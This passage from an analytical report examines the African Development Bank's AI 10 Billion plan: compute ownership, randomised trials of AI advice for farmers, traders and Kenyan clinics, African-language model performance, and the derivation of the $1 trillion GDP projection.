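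The Bank may also be able to draw on expertise from South Korea. In September it signed a three-year letter of intent on AI with the country's National Information Society Agency (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB Signs Three-Year AI Letter of Intent With Korea's NIA*). Letters of intent usually don't commit anyone to spend money.

### Trust

Trust covers the laws and institutions that give people reason to rely on a service. A hospital is more likely to share records for training a model if the law specifies who may use them, and a nurse has more reason to follow the model's advice if someone independent has tested the model.

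The Bank asked the African Union and regional blocs to adopt a shared framework for trustworthy AI by December 2026. It asked donors to fund a facility to train 1,000 supervisors of AI risk, about 18 per country. It also wanted companies to publish "model cards", which describe how a model was built and tested. The cards should be in at least three African Union languages and include a bias audit. By 2030, the Bank wanted 20 countries to have public registers of the algorithms in use and AI laws that auditors can check compliance with.

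When the report came out, Mauritius and Egypt had published AI guidelines, and Kenya's data protection law included provisions on fairness. Enforcing rules like these costs much more than writing them. OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study based on a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, similarly says that AI governance also means strengthening the people and institutions that apply the rules. The 1,000 supervisors may therefore do more good than another framework.

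Trust also affects demand for computing power. Given Lokshin's results, a government may attract more foreign customers to its data centre by funding a data protection office than by subsidising electricity.

### Owning compute or renting it

In *Africa's AI Moment*, UNDP argues that if Africa does not own its digital foundations, it will "continually pay rent to those who do". Governments do pay this rent, mostly in foreign currency. But owning a local data centre reduces payments abroad by less than it seems, because the chips, which account for most of the cost, are imported and have to be replaced every few years.

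Continuity of service is a better argument for local data centres. In March 2024, damage to several undersea cables cut internet service across much of West Africa and made services hosted abroad hard to reach. United Nations University's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots* points out that local data centres can keep working through such cuts. To do so, they need their own backup power and software that does not depend on a model running overseas.

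Foreign governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare recounted in October 2026 in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". A ministry that relied on one of them would have needed a replacement at once. Running one locally would have required both local chips and an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, and the United States controls exports of advanced chips too.

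A data centre's location doesn't determine who controls it. US law can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store in other countries, so if a government moves its records from Amazon's servers in Ireland to Amazon's servers in Cape Town, they are still subject to US jurisdiction.

The main argument for renting computing power is scale. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI Is a Nvidia Sales Channel Using Development Language* cites projections that the four largest US cloud companies will invest $690 billion in 2026. AI 10 Billion's $1 billion a year equals about 13 hours of that investment. The gap is a decisive reason not to try to match the leading AI laboratories, but few African governments need to match them to run services such as a farm advice line.

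The *World Development Report 2026* argues that if every country builds its own AI infrastructure, each one pays more, and small countries suffer most because they can't reach an efficient scale alone. The spending also takes money from health, education and other infrastructure. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* adds that governments already carrying heavy debt have little room for costly AI industrial policies, and recommends that they help businesses adopt AI instead.

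Idle machines are the most serious practical risk. As an example with invented figures, suppose a chip, with its share of the server, building and staff, costs $40,000 over a four-year life, and its electricity costs 30 cents for each hour of use. If the chip is always busy, each hour costs $1.44. If it is busy a quarter of the time, each useful hour costs $4.87. If a foreign cloud provider charges $3 an hour, the owner has to keep the chip busy about 42% of the time to break even. Free electricity would lower that threshold only to 38%, so finding users matters far more than finding cheap power.

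UNDP's *Local AI compute infrastructure in Africa* examines six deployments hosted by African countries and how investment in advanced machines can lead to a lasting national capability (UNDP). Its subtitle refers to lessons on "governance and effective use", which are also the hard parts for the African Compute Initiative, a research project at the University of Cape Town. At the project's first workshop, participants discussed several meanings of fairness, such as equal shares of the machines, equal waiting times and equal access for each institution, and one participant noted that these can conflict (University of Cape Town's *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*).

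Lesotho has chosen to assess its computing needs before building anything, according to *Lesotho Is First to Apply UN AI Blueprint* (Whitehead, 2026). The same approach seems sensible for any of the initiative's twenty countries, and the country analysis would be a natural place for the assessment.

Some proposals combine owning and renting. African Business suggests pairing some local capacity with cloud services from abroad, with Kenya, South Africa, Morocco and Nigeria as possible regional providers. ICTworks would have Africans own the open language data, small models and shared regional computing, and use the most advanced models from elsewhere under agreements they can leave. It also argues that a bloc of countries has some bargaining power over chips, while a single country has none.

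The Bank's data embassies would pool machines in a similar way. The World Economic Forum (2026) gives the example of Estonia, which already has an agreement to keep data in Luxembourg under legal protection. African governments would have to trust a neighbour as much as Estonia trusts Luxembourg, and some may prefer to store their data with a company in Frankfurt.

UNDP argues for ownership, but its own programmes only partly follow that argument. The AI Hub's startups train on machines in Italy. In August 2026, UNDP began pilots with the Swiss organisation DFINITY to help governments run AI services without the large cloud companies (Sabin, 2026, *UN agency and DFINITY launch sovereign AI pilots for governments*). In October, it signed a partnership with GSMA, the mobile operators' association, that makes better access to compute a priority (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African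 AI*).

For most of the twenty countries, it looks better to rent computing power at first and use local machines for sensitive records and for services that must keep running if a cable is cut. If one country spent its average yearly share of the initiative's money, $50 million, on chips at the invented price above, it would get 1,250 chips. They could supply about 11 million GPU-hours a year, more than the World Economic Forum's estimate of three years' unmet demand for training across the continent.

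## What trials show about AI for farmers, traders, factories and clinics

Electricity, chips and data are only worth paying for if the services that use them help people. UNDP gives four examples of such services, for farmers, market traders, factories and primary clinics, and some have much more evidence behind them than others. Most studies measure whether people use a service or whether its answers are right. Fewer measure incomes or health, because these vary so much that researchers need thousands of participants to detect a modest change.

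### Voice advice for farmers

To use a voice advisory service, a farmer calls a number or speaks into an app. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text, and another program often translates it into English. The service then searches a library of approved farming material, and a language model writes an answer based on the results. Software translates the answer back and reads it aloud. Five teams built pilot services with voice access in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, according to *Building AI based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2025), by the Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global.

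Mistakes pass down this chain, so if the software misrecognizes the name of a pest, the model may give advice about the wrong insect. Models also make factual errors of their own, which is why the library matters. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) cites tests in which even leading models scored below 70% for factual accuracy on general knowledge, and examines whether training a model on checked farming facts helps.

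Christina Matsenga, in Malawi, needed help with a goat that had stopped eating. She had no smartphone, so a local support agent photographed the animal, sent the pictures to a chatbot called Ulangizi and read out its advice in Chichewa. Her alternative was a 25-mile trip to see a government adviser, according to Devex's *The AI apps helping the world's low-income farmers work smarter*. These advisers, known as extension officers, are scarce across the continent. Kenya has about one for every 5,000 farmers (Pethe, 2026, *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*).

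No completed randomised trial appears to have measured how a language-model adviser affects African farmers' harvests or incomes. The most detailed evidence is 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a survey of 450 Kenyan users of an app that the nonprofit Digital Green originally built with OpenAI's GPT-4. Seven in ten said they had applied the app's advice in the past month, and 96% said their farming had improved.

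These answers are encouraging, but without a comparison group nobody can separate the app's effect from that of a good season. The users were also not typical of farmers. Just over half had been to university or a polytechnic, and 72% were men. Only 19% counted voice search among the most useful features, compared with 80% for typed search. This could be a problem for a plan built around voice, or it may only reflect who had the app. In user tests described in Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, voice mattered most to farmers with less education.

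60 Decibels also asked farmers what they had done after their last question and compared this with the app's answer. Two-thirds said they had acted, but only 49% of the actions matched the advice even partly. If that 49% applies to the people who acted, about a third of users did something the app had recommended.

A much smaller study in Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (2026), tested a service in which an extension officer checks the model's draft before the farmer sees it. The 36 farmers surveyed strongly agreed that this check made them trust the advice more. Most also estimated that the service had saved most of their crop, but estimates from 36 people are not good evidence. The check seems sensible for pesticide doses, although officers could not check every answer in a country with one officer per 5,000 farmers.

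### What phone advice achieved before AI

Older phone services give a better idea of the likely effect on harvests, because researchers have tested several in large randomised trials. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combines six trials of text messages in East Africa. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) covers a service in the Indian state of Odisha that provided recorded voice advice from human agronomists. *One Size Fits All?* covers a Nigerian trial of an app that calculates how much fertiliser each rice farmer should use.

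| Place | Sample | Service | Effect compared with farmers who didn't get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 128,000 farmers | Text messages | Odds of adopting a recommended practice up 22% (95% confidence interval 16–29%) |
| Odisha, India | 13,675 rice farmers | Voice messages and a question line | Yield up 1.7% and harvest up 4.1%; effect on profit too imprecise to rely on |
| Nigeria | Rice-growing households | Personalised fertiliser advice | Yield up 7% and profit up 10% |
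| Malawi | 118 farmer groups | Messages, videos, a hotline, radio clubs and group selling | Crop sales up $65 per household; no effect on productivity |

If 10 farmers in 100 would adopt a practice without the messages, a 22% rise in the odds means that about 12 would adopt it with them.

The Odisha trial is the closest to what UNDP has in mind, because farmers could record a question and hear an answer within a few days. In the first season they spent an average of 28 minutes on the service. The service raised harvests by 9% in areas that had too much rain, but had almost no effect where rivers flooded suddenly. Cole and colleagues also estimated yields from satellite images, which showed a gain in the first year and none in the second. They suspect that out-of-date plot boundaries explain the difference. Two of the four researchers worked for the organisation that developed the service.

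Stewart Collis of the Gates Foundation expects AI to raise farm productivity by 15% and incomes by as much as 25%, or about $160 to $170 a season for an African farmer, according to Qian (2026), in *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？*. He spoke around the launch of Shennong Zao, a Chinese-built farm adviser that works in Swahili. A 15% gain would be more than eight times the rise in yields in Odisha.

AI could do better than recorded messages because it answers a farmer's own question within seconds. The evidence on whether tailored advice works better is mixed. The Nigerian app produced the largest gains in the table, but Fabregas and colleagues found that text messages had more effect when they were repeated, not when they included more detailed local information.

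Better evidence is coming. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is the registration for a trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, half of which get the app. The trial runs until March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes another trial, in 317 localities, that is due to finish in January 2028. A third trial, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, covers 240 villages in northern Nigeria, but it can't show how farmers would have done without the AI tool because all of them can use it.

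The Kenyan trial, planned for about 3,000 households, will probably show clearly whether farmers change their practices, but not whether they earn more. Cole and colleagues surveyed 5,204 farmers and calculated that they would have needed a survey about ten times as large to measure profits precisely. If the Nakuru results show no clear effect on income, the trial may have been too small to detect one.

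### When farmers can't afford to follow the advice

In the survey of the pilots in Kenya and Bihar, the Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global found that half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice said they lacked the inputs or the money. A third of farmers found the advice hard to understand.

The Nigerian fertiliser trial tested the effect of money directly by giving another group of households both the advice and enough money to buy the recommended fertiliser. Their yields rose by about 20%, nearly three times the gain from advice alone.

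Farmers also can't or won't pay much for advice. In *Try before you buy*, another Nigerian experiment, farmers were willing to pay $1 to $2 a year for different kinds of tailored advice. Those who had already used such a service for two years would pay 19% to 85% more, or about $1.20 to $3.70. These amounts did not fully cover the cost of providing the service. The hypothetical advice line described earlier would cost $3 per farmer each year to run, so most of its users would probably need a subsidy.

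Some companies combine advice with credit so farmers can buy what they need. The Nigerian company Crop2Cash launched an AI telephone hotline on 3 July 2024, according to GSMA's *Ensuring food security by solving the agricultural information gap*. GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025) attributes a 70% rise in farmers' incomes to the company's grant-funded project. Farmers reported this figure themselves, and there was apparently no comparison group. The hotline launched in the final month of the project, which ran from November 2022 to July 2024, so it can't explain much of the rise.

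In a small experiment in Kaduna state, only 38% of farmers had fully repaid their Crop2Cash loans more than a year after repayments began, even though borrowers had to put down a deposit, usually 10% to 30% of the loan, and have no earlier default with the company. These borrowers were not chosen using an AI score, but an AI farm adviser that steers farmers towards credit would expose them to the same risk of default.

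### Payment and credit tools for traders

A market trader usually has no payslips, accounts or property deeds to show a bank. A digital lender uses other records, such as phone top-ups, mobile-money payments and earlier loans. A model trained on past borrowers uses these records to give the trader a score, which estimates her chance of repaying. If her score meets the lender's minimum, the lender sends a loan to her phone, up to a set limit. It then adds her repayment record to the data for the next decision.

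These scores do help predict who will repay. Björkegren and Grissen (2020) used phone records from outside Africa and found that the fifth of borrowers their model rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it rated safest. But a score that predicts repayment may not predict whether the loan will help the borrower. Suppose a lender charges 10% for a one-month loan and 8% of borrowers never repay anything. The lender still gets back $101.20 for every $100 it lends, before its other costs, so it can make a profit even if about one customer in twelve gets into serious trouble.

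The best African trial of the loans themselves was in Nigeria, where Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) worked with a digital lender that approved some applicants at random, regardless of credit score. About three months later, the approved applicants reported substantially higher well-being than the others. The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending or resilience to shocks, and could rule out large short-term changes in either direction.

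In Kenya, Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021) compared people just above and just below the minimum score for M-Shwari, a mobile loan from a bank and the phone company Safaricom. The two groups were nearly identical, except that only those above the minimum could borrow. Their households were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something, such as medicine or schooling, after a bad event. The loans helped them get through emergencies rather than make their businesses more productive.

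In surveys published in 2018 by CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, about half of digital borrowers in Kenya and 56% in Tanzania said they had repaid a loan late. About 12% in Kenya and 31% in Tanzania had defaulted. Kenya has since required digital lenders to have a licence, so the rates may be lower now. Even so, defaults were common enough that any project under AI 10 Billion should probably publish default rates as well as the number of loans.

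OECD's *Harnessing AI in Finance for Financial Inclusion in Africa* gives a typical example of the more common kind of figure. More than 380,000 small Ethiopian firms borrowed a total of $150 million without collateral through AI credit scoring, according to Kifiya, the company behind it. That averages about $395 per firm. These figures show that the system can operate on a large scale, but not whether the firms grew or repaid their loans, or how many would have found a loan elsewhere.

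Mobile payments have been studied for longer than AI credit. Suri and Jack (2016) estimated that M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile-money service, had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty, partly by helping women move from farming into business. Most of that benefit came from a cheap and safe way to send money, which doesn't require AI. AI can help payment companies spot fraud and answer customers' questions, but good evidence of how this affects traders' incomes is hard to find.

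### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

Some of the most useful evidence on AI for traders comes from a trial of a service that UNDP does not list. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen group a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. An owner could describe a problem, such as falling sales, and get suggestions within seconds. The other owners received a standard business guide. The researchers tracked both groups' revenue and profits for about five months.

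On average, the adviser had no detectable effect, but owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who started out weaker did about 8% worse than similar owners with the printed guide. Both groups used the adviser, but the weaker owners appear from the chat records to have asked for help with much harder problems, which a few paragraphs of text were less likely to solve.

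Subgroup results are less reliable than a trial's main result, and five months is a short time over which to judge a business. But the finding matters for AI 10 Billion because many of the traders it aims to reach probably resemble the weaker owners. A programme that reported only its average result could miss the harm to weaker owners.

GPT-4 is more than three years old, and current models give better business advice, so some of the harm may have gone away. A better model should more often flag a price cut that a shop can't afford, or prompt the owner to describe what they have already tried. But it still can't observe the shop directly, and an owner in trouble has less money to spend on testing a suggestion that might fail. Someone would need to repeat the trial with a 2026 model to find out how much has changed.

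### Quality and maintenance in factories

African evidence is thinnest for factories. There seems to be no published randomised trial of AI in an African factory, and most of the success stories come from companies that sell the equipment.

The technology is fairly well established. For maintenance, sensors on a machine record vibration, temperature or electrical current. A model learns the normal pattern and raises an alert when the readings drift, so a technician can replace a bearing before it breaks. For quality control, a camera photographs each item, and a model compares it with examples of good and faulty ones.

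Accurate models don't always save money. Suppose a bottling plant fills 10,000 bottles a day and 1% are faulty. A camera system catches 95% of the faulty bottles but also rejects 2% of the good ones. Each day it will stop 95 faulty bottles and throw out 198 good ones. This would be well worth it if a faulty bottle could make someone ill, but not if the only fault were a crooked label. Similarly, a maintenance alert is useless to a factory that has to wait six weeks for an imported part.

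Research from other countries suggests that management matters as much as software. Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai free consulting on basic practices that didn't involve AI, including recording defects and maintaining machines regularly. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with plants that received little more than an assessment. An African factory that doesn't record its breakdowns could probably gain a lot from written records and a regular maintenance routine, and it would need those records to train a model.

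Workers can also have good reasons to resist. Atkin and colleagues (2017) gave football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a new tool that wasted less material, but few firms adopted it. The cutters were paid by the piece, so learning a slower method cost them money. When the researchers offered workers in some firms a month's pay for showing they could use the tool, those firms became more likely to adopt it. A camera that counts each worker's mistakes could meet even stronger resistance.

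McElheran and colleagues (2025) used census data on American manufacturers and found that firms that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first and see gains later. Their data end in 2021, before modern language models, and these firms had steadier power and more engineers than most African ones. The study is a reason not to judge a factory project after one year, but it can't show how large the eventual gain would be in Ghana or Ethiopia.

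### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Clinics have the strongest evidence of the four, almost all of it from Penda Health, a private chain in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and usually works without a doctor in the room. Penda's tool, AI Consult, is part of the software where officers type their notes. At several points in a visit, it sends the notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The model checks them against instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. It returns a green, yellow or red signal, with an explanation if something looks wrong, and the officer decides what to do.

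Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which AI Consult seems to have worked well. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. She credits the tool and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home.

Penda and OpenAI published the first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). It compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Officers who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*.

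The study measured accuracy more than health. Doctors looked for errors in the written records of a sample of visits, so a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes may make their care look better than it was. The researchers also came mostly from the two organisations with the most to gain from a good result.

A second study dealt with both problems. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. Penda staff took part, but Kenyan and British research institutions led the trial. The main outcome was treatment failure, as judged by experts.

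Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect.

Adjustments do not usually reverse the direction of a result, but this one did because officers with and without AI were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585. A simple comparison of the totals is misleading if some clinics have sicker patients. The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, but it calls for more caution than if both figures had pointed the same way.

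The trial's best estimate is that AI Consult prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from thirteen fewer failures to one more. If the effect is real, it would be worthwhile for such a cheap tool. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.

The effect on the officers' work was much clearer. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. These results also depend on written notes. But the researchers found no improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever, the treatment of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition in children.

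The advice was sometimes wrong. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the model's responses as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The tool caused no serious harm in the trial, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

Officers ignored good advice more often than the model gave bad advice. They followed the responses fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The panel judged the officer's decision unjustified in 72% of cases. Most of the advice was sound, so the usual problem was probably that busy officers did not act on all of it.

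GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the models of late 2026 are several generations newer. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their results describe AI at one moment, not a fixed limit. Newer models should make fewer unsafe suggestions and raise fewer false alarms, which could persuade officers to take more notice. But a better model won't solve patients' lack of money for medicine or clinics' lack of laboratories. The accuracy results probably underestimate what AI can do now, while the small effect on health may be fairly similar with newer models.

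The benefit of AI Consult may depend more on the setting than on the model. Penda's clinics are urban and private, and managers already audit care and give officers feedback. A rural public clinic might have more mistakes to prevent, so the tool could help more there. But such a clinic might also keep its records on paper, which AI Consult could not read.

### How well the models handle African languages

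UNDP's farm services depend on African languages, which the Penda trial did not test because Kenyan clinicians normally write their notes in English. In 2024 OpenAI published results for two of its models on a multiple-choice test of school science that it had translated into several African languages. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 95% |
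| Swahili | 84% | 87% |
| Hausa | 29% | 75% |
| Amharic | 27% | 71% |
| Yoruba | 32% | 66% |

GPT-4, the model behind the Kenyan business adviser, did little better than guessing in three of these languages. GPT-4o, released just over a year later, did far better in all three but still got about a third of the Yoruba questions wrong. Results in African languages therefore go out of date quickly, and current models almost certainly do better than both.

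Open models, which governments can run on their own machines, have been weaker. Adelani and colleagues (2024) found that the best open model at the time reached only 63% of GPT-4o's performance on IrokoBench, a set of tests covering 17 African languages. Translating the questions into English first helped some models. This supports using translation in farm services, but translation can lose the local name of a pest or weed.

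Results from Rwanda are more encouraging. Rutunda and colleagues (2026) collected questions from community health workers and compared answers from five language models with those of local clinicians. The models scored higher than the clinicians, and only slightly lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. However, experts graded written answers, and the study involved no patients.

Speech is harder for AI to handle than text because callers use dialects, switch languages in the middle of a sentence and phone from noisy places. A system that scores well in written Hausa may also still do poorly in a language with a hundredth as much text online. Before a service opens to the public, its developers should test the whole system on recordings of real callers and publish the results for each language, with separate figures for women and older people.

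### Cost per user, and who pays when the grant ends

Running the model is often the cheapest part of using AI. In the Penda trial it cost about 4 cents per patient, not counting computers, software development and staff time. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost to run. Newer models may cost more or less, depending on their size and how much they reason before answering.

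Farm advice has become much cheaper too. Pethe puts the cost of persuading one farmer to change one practice at about $35 with ordinary extension visits and $3.50 with Digital Green's videos. Digital Green hopes Farmer.Chat can cut this to about 35 cents. Whether it does will depend on how many farmers follow the advice, which the Nakuru trial should help establish.

In Nigeria, farmers answer about 72% of the free voice calls in Hausa that a World Bank-funded project sends them and hear about 82% of each message, according to Precision Development's *Digital Precision Agricultural Extension (DPAE) platform Nigeria*. Because farmers pay nothing, the calls will last only as long as someone else funds them.

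Services that depend on outside money can close suddenly. Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health, had registered more than two million people for medical consultations by phone. It had begun to add AI when its parent collapsed in 2023, and the service closed. Failed pilots rarely produce a final report, so it is hard to know how common such closures are.

The Odisha service had a better outcome because its founders planned from the start to hand it over. They transferred it to the state government in 2023, when it served nearly 3 million farmers, and it now reaches more than 6 million. For AI 10 Billion, the equivalent would be for a ministry to agree in writing, before the Bank approves the loan, to pay the running costs.

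## How the one-trillion-dollar projection was made

The projection behind AI 10 Billion is that AI could make the whole African economy 24% bigger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. This is a much larger gain than in farm-advice trials in India and Nigeria, which raised yields by about 2% and 7%. Bazara Tech, the consultancy that wrote the Bank's 2025 report, seems to have worked from the top down, taking an estimate of what AI will add to the world economy and assigning Africa a share.

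### Two paths to 2035

The African Development Bank expects Africa's GDP to reach $4.23 trillion in 2035 on the continent's current path, and $5.23 trillion with AI and the right conditions for adopting it. The bank's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025) equates the extra $1 trillion to nearly one-third of Africa's current output, so current output must be a little over $3 trillion. The table is based on $3.1 trillion and ten years of growth.

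| | Output now | Output in 2035 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current path | $3.1 trillion | $4.23 trillion | 3.2% |
| With AI | $3.1 trillion | $5.23 trillion | 5.4% |

To reach the projection, AI would have to add about two percentage points of growth every year for a decade. The Bank's roadmap has three phases: "ignition" from 2025 to 2027, "consolidation" to 2031 and "scale" to 2035. If the first phase produces no extra output, AI would have to add almost three points in each of the other eight years.

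The current path also looks pessimistic. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Regional Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts growth of 4.3% for sub-Saharan Africa in 2026, after 4.5% in 2025. If all of Africa grew at 4.3% for ten years, its output would reach about $4.7 trillion, roughly halfway from the current path to the AI target, without AI. This comparison is rough, because the IMF's region leaves out most of North Africa and its growth rates exclude inflation. But it shows how an AI programme could appear successful just because the starting forecast was too low.

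### A share of $25 trillion

In one of the Bank's three scenarios, "Status Quo Drift", pilot projects multiply but stay small, and Africa captures about 1% of the global gain from AI, or roughly $250 billion. In another, "Full Flywheel Activation", all five enablers improve together and Africa captures 4%, or $1 trillion. Both figures imply a global gain of $25 trillion.

The middle scenario is called fragmentation. WATHI's excerpts from the report don't include an amount for it, but each percentage point of the global gain is worth $250 billion, so a 2% share would be $500 billion and a 3% share would be $750 billion.

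These scenarios don't quite match the two paths. The $5.23 trillion is exactly the current path plus $1 trillion, so the current path apparently includes no gain from AI. Yet the Bank expects a gain of $250 billion even if little changes. By the Bank's own figures, then, improving the five enablers would add only $750 billion of the $1 trillion.

The Bank also expects governments to collect an extra $150 billion a year in tax by 2035, as BusinessDay reported. That is 15% of $1 trillion, close to the average share of income that African governments collect now. The Bank probably calculated the tax figure by taking 15% of the projection, in which case it adds no separate support for the projection.

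### Where the $25 trillion might come from

African Leadership Magazine's *AI and Africa* puts the global gain at more than $25 trillion by 2035 but cites no source. Two well-known forecasts are consistent with that figure.

The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2023 that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, according to *AI’s Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts* (O'Sullivan, 2023). McKinsey added up the value of individual business uses, such as cheaper customer service, which is not the same as extra GDP.

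The accounting firm PwC forecast in April 2025 that AI could raise world GDP by up to 15 percentage points by 2035 (*AI could boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points*, 2025). Fifteen per cent comes to $25 trillion if world output would otherwise be about $167 trillion that year, which is plausible since it is around $120 trillion now. PwC's forecast is the likelier source of the $25 trillion figure because it uses the same end year and appeared two months before the date on the Bank's report, but this is a guess from the numbers.

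Whichever it was, $25 trillion is at or near the top of the range. PwC's projected gain falls to 8% if trust and cooperation are weaker, and to 1% in its pessimistic case, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI could boost global GDP by 15 per cent by 2035* (2025). The table applies three possible values for Africa's share of the gain to each of PwC's three cases. The middle column uses 2.5%, about Africa's share of world output on the Bank's current path.

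| Global gain in 2035 | Africa gets 1% | Africa gets 2.5% | Africa gets 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ($1.7 trillion) | $17 billion | $42 billion | $67 billion |
| 8% ($13.3 trillion) | $133 billion | $333 billion | $533 billion |
| 15% ($25 trillion) | $250 billion | $625 billion | $1 trillion |

The Bank's headline figure is in the bottom right-hand corner, where both numbers are highest. To reach it, Africa would also have to gain more from AI than the rest of the world, 24% of output against 15%, although Africa's readiness score is less than half the G20's.

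That could happen, because countries that start far behind have more room to catch up. But in an IMF model by Cerutti and colleagues (2025), growth gains in advanced economies are more than double those in less-developed ones unless poorer countries become much better prepared. If Africa's gain were half of the global 15%, it would be worth about $317 billion, or just over 1% of the total, which is close to the Bank's drift scenario.

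Forecasts of this kind also differ in whether they report annual or cumulative totals. The research firm IDC predicted that AI would add $19.9 trillion to the world economy over several years to 2030, with $4.9 trillion of that in 2030 itself (Axios' *AI will add $19.9 trillion to global economy by 2030, IDC predicts* (2024)). The Bank adds its $1 trillion to a single year's GDP, so its $25 trillion has to be an annual figure. If it were cumulative and grew at the same pace as IDC's, Africa's 4% would be worth only about $250 billion in the final year.

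The same problem probably affects a 2024 GSMA estimate, quoted by the MIT Kuo Sharper Center, that AI could add up to $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. If that were an annual figure, the continent's output would have to almost double in six years.

### The sector split

The Bank expects five sectors to produce 58% of the gain. The dollar amounts below follow from its percentages.

| Sector | Share of the gain | Extra output in 2035 |
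|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 20% | $200 billion |
| Wholesale and retail | 14% | $140 billion |
| Manufacturing | 9% | $90 billion |
| Finance | 8% | $80 billion |
| Health | 7% | $70 billion |
| Everything else | 42% | $420 billion |

According to MEXC's *Artificial Intelligence to add $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035* (2025), the consultants chose the sectors with a scoring model that combined each sector's share of GDP, its digital readiness and its potential to help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Such a model can rank sectors, but it can't show how many dollars AI will add to each. The third criterion measures how desirable a gain would be, which has little to do with its size. Neither the Bank's announcement nor WATHI's excerpts explain how the consultants converted scores into percentages.

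The agriculture figure is the easiest to test. Farming makes up roughly 16% of African output. If that is still true in 2035, farming would be worth about $680 billion without AI, and AI would have to raise it by about 30% to match the projection. The Gates Foundation's optimistic forecast for the increase in farm productivity is half that.

The $70 billion figure for health has a different problem. Statisticians usually value a public clinic's output by what the clinic costs to run. If AI helps nurses make fewer mistakes, patients benefit but GDP stays the same, at least until healthier people work more. AI could therefore do a lot of good in clinics without producing much of the $70 billion.

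In retail, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Informal outlets handle more than 90% of transactions, and official statistics capture them poorly. If digital payment and credit tools bring traders into the records, measured GDP could rise without anyone selling more.

### How IMF economists estimate the gain

The most detailed independent estimate comes from Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, a study of sub-Saharan Africa by IMF staff. They work from the bottom up, multiplying three numbers for each sector:

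- **exposure**, the share of tasks that AI can affect
- **adoption**, the share of firms or workers that use it
- **savings**, how much cheaper AI makes each task

They then weight each sector by its sales relative to GDP and add up the results:

Productivity gain = sum over all sectors of (sales ÷ GDP) × exposure × adoption × savings

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. When it rises, investment becomes more profitable and firms buy more equipment, so GDP rises by more than productivity does:

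GDP gain ≈ productivity gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

Suppose banks' sales equal 5% of GDP, AI can affect 40% of their tasks, 20% of banks use AI, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%. The economy's productivity then rises by 0.12%. If half of all income goes to the owners of capital, GDP rises by 0.24%.

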